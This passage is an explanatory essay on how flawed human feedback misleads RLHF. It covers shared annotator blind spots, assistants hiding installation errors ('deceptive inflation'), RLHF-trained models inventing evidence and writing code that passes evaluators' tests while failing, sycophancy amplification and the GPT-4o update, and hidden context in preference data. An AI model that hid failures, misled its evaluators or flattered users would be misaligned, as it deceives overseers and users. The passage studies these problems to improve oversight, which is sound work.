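In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that personas are the wrong explanation. They found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it was measured on groups of up to 20 prompts and would probably be weaker for single prompts. When they instead told a model to act evil, its misconduct didn't depend on distance. Rewriting training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average.

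Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn *conditional personas*, which appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. This would fit both sets of results. If fine-tuning simply replaced the assistant with a malicious character, its misconduct shouldn't depend so much on distance or format. Conditional personas would also mean that a small amount of feedback could select the intended goal for prompts like those the annotators saw and leave another goal in place for other prompts.

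## Whether false feedback cancels out or teaches the wrong goal

A learner can recover from false labels if the errors are random, because the correct labels eventually outnumber them. But if annotators all overlook the same thing, more labels can make the learner more confident in the wrong goal.

Suppose the person in the coding example wants working code, and the two goals favour different programs in every pair. The learner assumes that annotators choose what their goal favours 90% of the time. Each choice of the working program then multiplies the odds that the person wants working code by nine, which is log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence for that goal. Each choice of the good-looking program is 3.17 bits of evidence against it. This evidence can add up without limit, but the mutual information can't exceed the 1 bit the learner needs to tell which goal is right.

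| What annotators do | What the learner assumes | Working | Average evidence for the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Err at random 40% of the time | 90% accuracy | 0.6 × 3.17 − 0.4 × 3.17 | 0.63 bits |
| Miss hidden faults and pick the good-looking program 80% of the time | 90% accuracy | 0.2 × 3.17 − 0.8 × 3.17 | −1.90 bits |
| The same | The true rate | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.17 | 0.06 bits |

In the last row, the learner knows that people who want working code pick the good-looking program 80% of the time, and that people who want good-looking code pick it 90% of the time. People who want working code are thus twice as likely to pick the working program (20% versus 10%), so that choice gives the learner 1 bit of evidence for the right goal. They are slightly less likely to pick the good-looking program (80% versus 90%), so that choice gives 0.17 bits of evidence against it.

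With random errors, the learner is overconfident but tends toward the right goal. After 11 labels there is a 25% chance that most of them favour the wrong goal, in which case the learner would be at least 90% sure that goal is right. That chance shrinks as labels accumulate. With the shared blind spot, ten labels will typically split eight to two in favour of the wrong goal, and the learner will be almost certain that goal is right.

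The labels in the last two rows are identical, so their falsehood alone can't explain the harm. The harm depends on how the errors depart from the human model. Given enough labels, a learner settles on the goal whose predicted choices come closest to the annotators' actual choices. Here the right goal predicts that annotators will pick the good-looking program 10% of the time, and the wrong goal predicts 90%. They actually pick it 80% of the time, so the wrong goal fits better. Random errors can be far more common than the learner expects without changing which goal fits better, as long as annotators are right more than half the time.

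A learner that knows the true rate can still find the right goal, but slowly. It would need about 100 of these labels on average to reach odds of 99 to one, compared with about three from annotators who really are 90% accurate. If people who want good-looking code also picked it only 80% of the time, the labels would carry no information about the goal. The learner also has to get the rate from somewhere other than the choices, because those fit either goal.

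### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators can share a blind spot because none of them can see everything the system did. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the annotator sees only a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that annotators form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and are more likely to choose the option with the higher expected reward under that belief. A learner that assumes the annotators saw everything will infer how good each course of action looks to them rather than how good it is.

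In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is blank, the annotator doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the job 0. The annotator thinks a blank log means a hidden failure 25% of the time, so they value a blank log at −1.5 on average.

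| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on this annotator's labels would teach the assistant to hide errors unless the annotator thought at least two-thirds of blank logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind for their own version of the example, and their simulated assistant changed its behaviour where they predicted.

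They call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy exhibits it relative to another policy if it looks better on average and leads the annotator to overestimate its results by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

A suspicious annotator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose another installation is worth 5 if it succeeds, and that success leaves a blank log. The assistant can also print a long report, which the annotator dislikes reading, so success with a report is worth 4. Skipping the job is worth 0 and also leaves a blank log. An annotator who thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped job will value it at 2.5, so the assistant learns to print the report, although the annotator would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the policy makes the annotator underestimate its results less but also makes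 the results worse. A very trusting annotator causes trouble too, because the assistant can then skip the job.

They prove that a policy that looks best without being best must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best without looking best. The proof requires that what happened fully determines what the annotator sees. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

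The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

An annotator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would not have this problem. In the example, they would know that the assistant always hides errors, treat every blank log as a failure, and correctly value the policy at 0. But training changes the assistant's behaviour, so a belief about it that was reasonable when labelling began may be wrong by the end.

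### What a learner can recover if it knows the annotator's beliefs

A learner might do better if it accounted for the annotator's limited view. But Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the annotator's beliefs may leave some of the true values undetermined. Two sets of values are indistinguishable if they give the same average, up to a constant, under every belief the annotator forms.

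For example, a successful installation looks the same to the annotator whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the annotator considers the two equally likely, valuing the installation at 6 in both cases leads to the same feedback as valuing it at 2 without suppression and 10 with it, because both average 6. A learner that inferred the second set of values might suppress errors on purpose. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which behaviour is best.

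In four small cases, Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew a simulated annotator's beliefs. It found the best policy in three cases, while an ordinary learner found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case still left the values ambiguous. They also describe a case where some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than trying to look good.

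When no ambiguity remains, they prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The strength of this guarantee depends on how well the annotator's beliefs separate different outcomes, and it is weak if two outcomes nearly always look alike.

Nobody can write down an annotator's beliefs about every command an agent might have run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. It assumes that a program's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the annotator cares about it. The annotator rates the program the same way, but using the features they believe are present.

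The table adapts one of their examples, with ratings added for illustration. Program D contains a security hole that the annotator hasn't noticed.

| Program | Security hole | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the learner has only the first four ratings and knows what the annotator believed about each program. It can infer from program D that validity is worth 4, then from A that a syntax error is worth −2 and from B that simplicity is worth 1. It can infer nothing about the value of a security hole, because the annotator never believed one was present. A learner that wrongly assumed the annotator had noticed the hole in D would conclude that security holes are worth 0.

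The annotator noticed the hole this time and rated program E −1, so the learner can infer that a hole is worth −5. It can then use that value to correct the annotator's rating of D from 4 to −1.

Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever adding and subtracting the feature combinations the annotator believes in can produce every combination that actually occurs. They call such a belief model *complete*. Annotators can therefore overlook a fault often, as long as they sometimes recognize it and the learner has accurate information about when they recognized it. The main theory also assumes exact numerical ratings, which people rarely give.

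The learner can use a broader belief model than the right one if the broader model *covers* the right one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the right one can. If the broader model is also complete, the learner will still infer the correct values. But a broader model may leave more ambiguity. In one example, a robot hand has to press a button in a two-by-two grid, and the annotator watches from below. The annotator can't tell whether the hand is pressing just above the button or just below it, so a learner that allows these to have different values can't determine either value. If the learner assumes that mirror images are worth the same, the ambiguity disappears.

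Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity as the list of features. To represent what the annotator believes, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They would use this imitation and human feedback to estimate the value of each feature, then apply those values to the full model's better understanding of the same behaviour. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. It depends on the imitation having the same blind spots as the annotators, but a model that imitates people's answers may not represent the world internally as they do.

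### When training changes the signal

So far the annotators' error rate has been treated as constant. In practice, RLHF rewards whatever they approve of, including outputs with faults they don't notice. Their approval may therefore be a good guide to quality before training but a worse one afterwards.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the change after RLHF:

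| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were then wrong more than half the time. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

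The models had become better at avoiding the evaluators' checks. The question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

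Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark instead of using human labels directly, because evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63), and the final evaluators were real people. In a further experiment, models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

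A rise in false approvals can greatly reduce the information in each judgement. Suppose half of all programs work and annotators approve 90% of those. If they also approve 30% of the broken programs, an approved program works 75% of the time, and each judgement provides 0.30 bits of information about whether the program works. If they approve 48% of the broken programs, roughly the rate in the programming experiment, an approved program works 65% of the time, and each judgement provides 0.16 bits.

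### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with users. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

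OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down from a user usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and this error biases many people's ratings in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more.

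OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and measures such as their ratings were favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. A test can't reveal an error in the training feedback if it relies on feedback with the same error. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

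### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how annotators' slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in a model. They use a standard description of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

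Suppose a model agrees with 30% of users' false claims before training, and annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of only 0.2. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, the same annotator bias will lead the model to agree with 34% of false claims at β = 1, 76% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20.

Training may not increase sycophancy even if most annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 55% of annotators prefer agreement with a false claim, but in the tenth the claim is dangerous and 99% prefer the correction. The average reward then favours correction, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model fits and training is gentle, this average determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

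Harder training can reverse the result, because it gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers get −0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, get 3. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, and training at β = 0.1 slightly reduces their share, from 30% to 29%. But their share rises to 40% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 2. Developers who tested only gentle training would think the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

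Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher rewards to agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher reward, and more truthful on the rest, which were the majority.

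Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 would stop training from increasing agreement, though the model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which claims are false, and if annotators share the user's mistake, their labels won't identify the false claim.

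Agreement is only one possible bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in annotators' state could enter the reward model and grow in the same way. It proposes an audit to detect these shifts.

### How far better feedback can restore the signal

Defenders of human feedback can reply that developers can collect new labels on the trained model's outputs, give annotators tools for checking those outputs, and hire or train experts, rather than keep using old labels from hurried annotators.

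Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the value of new labels over four rounds of training. In each round they collected labels on the latest model's answers, fitted a new reward model and trained again. After one round, heavy training greatly reduced the answers' true reward even as their learned reward rose. After four rounds this collapse no longer happened. Pooling the labels from every round and restarting from the original model each time worked best. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behaviour learned earlier. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap between learned and true reward remained.

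A larger reward model simulated these annotators, and Wolf and colleagues treated its labels as correct. The experiment therefore shows that new labels can correct a reward model that has learned its annotators' preferences incorrectly, but it doesn't test errors that the annotators share. If people still pick the good-looking program 80% of the time, each new label adds another 1.9 bits of evidence for the wrong goal.

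In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that people tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Better checking can address these shared errors, which extra labels don't remove.

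Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used its verdicts where it was confident and had people judge the 280 sentences it was least sure about. Showing people the search results and quotations it had found raised their accuracy on these sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right. Where its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better still where it was right but worse than unaided people where it was wrong, because some of the fact-checker's errors had replaced their own.

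Combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with the majority judgement of people who saw only the evidence gave an accuracy of 91.3%, higher than either alone. But after more practice, people working without help reached 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

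Practice and good tools can therefore make labels considerably more accurate. These experiments don't show whether the improvement would last if a model were trained to win the approval of these people using these tools, because the Gemini models hadn't been. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming study were experienced programmers who could run the code, and the trained model still misled them. However, they had only ten minutes, and the benchmark's full set of tests exposed the faults they had missed.

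Careful checking is expensive, but a few checked labels can provide as much evidence as many unchecked ones. In the coding example, a label from an annotator who tests both programs and is right 90% of the time provides, on average, 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, or about 2.5, bits of evidence for the right goal. It would take 40 labels from annotators with the blind spot to provide the same amount, even if the learner knows their error rate. Developers could also carefully check a sample of pairs to estimate that error rate and correct the human model. They would have to repeat the checks during training, because the error rate may change with each new version of the model being trained.

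## Whether a signal can be separated from the context in which it was given

Careful checking can correct an annotator's mistakes. But on questions such as whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful, people's answers can change with the circumstances even when nobody makes a mistake.

Context can affect a label in three ways:

- It can change what the person wants. A programmer may choose the shorter of two programs for a weekend project and the better-tested one for a hospital.
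- It can change how they understand the question. When asked which answer is more helpful, one annotator may look for information and another for emotional support.
- It can determine whether they have a preference at all. An annotator who has to choose between two nearly identical greetings will click on one anyway.

A learner that knew about the hospital could learn from both of the programmer's choices. Annotators who read "helpful" differently need a clearer question. A learner can infer nothing about the annotator's goals from the click on a greeting, however much it knows about the circumstances.

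### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind | What happens | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
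| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the answer or misuses the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use it for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Research on constructed preferences has found that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when the same odds are given as a 10% mortality rate.

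Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. Developers can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answer options, or ask several questions about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. If swapping the options changes the answer, the annotator may not be reading carefully. Answers that reflect a genuine preference should be mostly consistent across all four tests.

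Annotators who consistently interpret an instruction differently can appear to have different values. Suppose a user has just lost their job, and one reply lists the benefits they can claim while the other consoles them. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "supportive", the first will choose the list every time and the second will choose the consolation. Because each is consistent, they appear to have different values. Yet they might agree completely if asked which reply was more informative and which was kinder. A developer who gave each of them a personalized assistant would then be mistaking a difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

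Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for this problem, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question. Another method is to look for groups that answer related questions alike but differ on one, which suggests they understood that question differently.

### Repeated and reworded questions in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

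The same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). These figures overstate the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved the same answer to the same prompt, and more than half of the PluriHarms comparisons were between prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness.

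For a stricter test, they took the 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
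| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the person may have judged it differently each time.

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally. The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could care about. They couldn't think of a reason to rate one ordinary greeting higher than another, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes.

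The design of PRISM suggests another explanation. People rated up to four models' opening replies side by side, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three clumsy ones and 10 next to three warmer ones. The person would have had a preference both times, but a learner given only the greeting and its score would be missing the other replies, which the score depended on.

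In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

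One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. For the app, many individuals changed their rating but the average hardly moved, so averaging over a large enough group would hide the effect of the wording. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that difference. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power, which may sound more like ordinary engineering.

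The other four pairs differed in harmfulness. In 8% of these comparisons, people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects group verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of prompts. They considered the half of annotators with the lower ratios more consistent. That half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so removing the less consistent annotators would make the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

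The researchers also repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded whether most of them rated each prompt as harmful. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results show 17 reversals out of 150 when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts.

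The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who rates three self-harm prompts 20, 50 and 90 for this reason may count as less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove people who make careful distinctions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't simply recruit more consistent groups.

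### Weak preferences and missing ones

A defender of standard methods can reply that people with real but weak preferences also give varying answers. If someone chooses program A over program B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model assigns A a reward 1.1 higher than B's, which may fairly describe what they want.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, but the result fits the expectation that weak preferences are less stable than strong ones. The researchers then built and tested their reward model on the strong preferences only.

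Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on varying answers when the person is weighing real considerations. Their objection is that other causes can produce the same numbers. Suppose three annotators each label the same pair four times, and each chooses A three times:

- One weighs speed against clarity and usually decides in favour of speed.
- One always picks the program on the left, where the interface put A three times.
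- One has no preference and clicks at random, which gives exactly this result a quarter of the time.

A standard reward model would treat all 12 labels alike. A more detailed noise model could include the position of the programs, but someone would still have to decide which influences on a choice count as part of what the person wants.

Unreliable labels may do the most damage on pairs with similar rewards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing the 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the models' accuracy by only about one percentage point, so developers who check only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

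### How the majority's favourite can lose

Even annotators with firm, genuine preferences can mislead a learner that doesn't know whose preferences it is seeing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions they followed.

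Suppose 60% of a coding assistant's users are experienced and 40% are beginners, and everyone labels without error:

| Rank | Experienced users (60%) | Beginners (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bare code | Commented code |
| Second | Commented code | Tutorial |
| Third | Tutorial | Bare code |

Bare code is most users' first choice and wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. Commented code wins 40% against bare code but 100% against the tutorial, an average of 70%. If every pair appears equally often, the reward model scores commented code about 0.3 higher than bare code. Training would then teach the assistant to comment its code for everyone.

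Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, whatever the hidden context, standard preference learning produces a reward model that ranks options by their average share of wins, as in Xing's three-program example. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. An option with a higher score has better predicted odds against every opponent, so it must also have a larger share of wins.

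Commented code could still be the better compromise, because nobody ranks it last. Whether it is depends on how strongly each group feels, which error-free choices don't reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover even the order of the options' average rewards from comparisons alone.

One example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose this information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the others, who find it a slight nuisance. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of labels will favour leaving it out. Numerical ratings would reveal the average if everyone used the scale in the same way.

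Under the Borda count, the ranking of two answers can also depend on whether a third is included. If the developers had left tutorials out of the comparisons, bare code would have beaten commented code by 60% to 40%. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the experienced users claimed to prefer tutorials to commented code, commented code's average would fall to 40%, and bare code would win with 60%.

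Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, options are still ranked correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every option's reward. The ranking can be wrong when context affects some options more than others, as with the Pell Grant, which matters more to low-income students.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the reward varies with the hidden context. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

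P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. Training finds the averages and standard deviations that make the recorded labels most probable.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 3 when annotators judge how helpful it is and −3 when they judge how harmless it is. A polite refusal has a reward of 0 either way. Both average 0, so a single score can't distinguish them, but the standard deviation is 3 for the detailed answer and 0 for the refusal. A cautious system could score each answer by the reward it has only a 1% chance of falling below. If rewards are normally distributed, that score is about −7 for the detailed answer and 0 for the refusal, so the system would refuse.

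The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The share of the variation in reward that the text accounted for (r²) was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The low figure for the combined data showed that something other than the text affected the labels, even though the training data did not indicate that there were two sets of instructions.

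They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
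| The same, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten or so fixed reward levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The version with fixed levels assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards instead of assuming a normal distribution. Scoring answers cautiously reduced the preference for harmful answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but learning a range of rewards did not do so by itself.

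A low r² shows that the learner is missing information, but not which information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors as hidden context, so a wide range of rewards could come from careless annotators, conflicting instructions or real differences in values. Caution may also be the wrong response. In the coding example, a cautious assistant would avoid bare code because beginners dislike it, when it could ask whether the user is a beginner.

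### What the person was choosing between

The options a person considered are another part of the context. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

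The paper proves that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the learner is as likely to add any given options as to leave them out. In its simulations, the worst errors occurred when the person and the robot each had options that the other lacked and the best option was one that only the robot considered.

An annotator who gives a preference label has both answers on the screen but may not have read them fully. If they stopped after the first paragraph of each, they were choosing between two opening paragraphs.

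### What preference datasets encode

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied what seven preference datasets could teach a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the differences between answers into a small number of recognizable features, such as jokes or bullet points. They distinguished *measurable preferences*, which are about features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from *expressed preferences*, the features that predict people's choices.

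How developers generate the answers people compare affects what they can measure. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM took its answers from many different models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both answers in every pair take the same position on a topic, developers can't learn which position people prefer, however many labels they collect.

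The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made people more likely to choose an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets. Unless the reward model is given the source of each label, that source becomes hidden context.

A label may also reflect something other than the value it seems to concern. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels might penalize answers for emphasizing sustainability even in conversations where it matters.

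Knowing which preferences a dataset encodes can help developers correct it. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of these votes, which raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) without noticeably worsening its performance on other tests. The researchers had to rely on their own judgement that the votes were wrong, because they could not have learned this from the votes alone.

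### Which context a learner can know

Developers can easily record much of the context of a label, including the instructions, the order of the answers, the alternatives on the screen and an anonymous identifier for the annotator. PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, propose recording the annotator's situation as well. But they count culture, experience and mood as part of that situation, and describe the factors involved as nearly infinite, so no record could be complete.

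Personal profiles may also explain less than expected. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. Traits could not have explained most of the variation, because the prompts ranged from harmless to very dangerous. Still, Li, Mire and colleagues found that models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to each individual.

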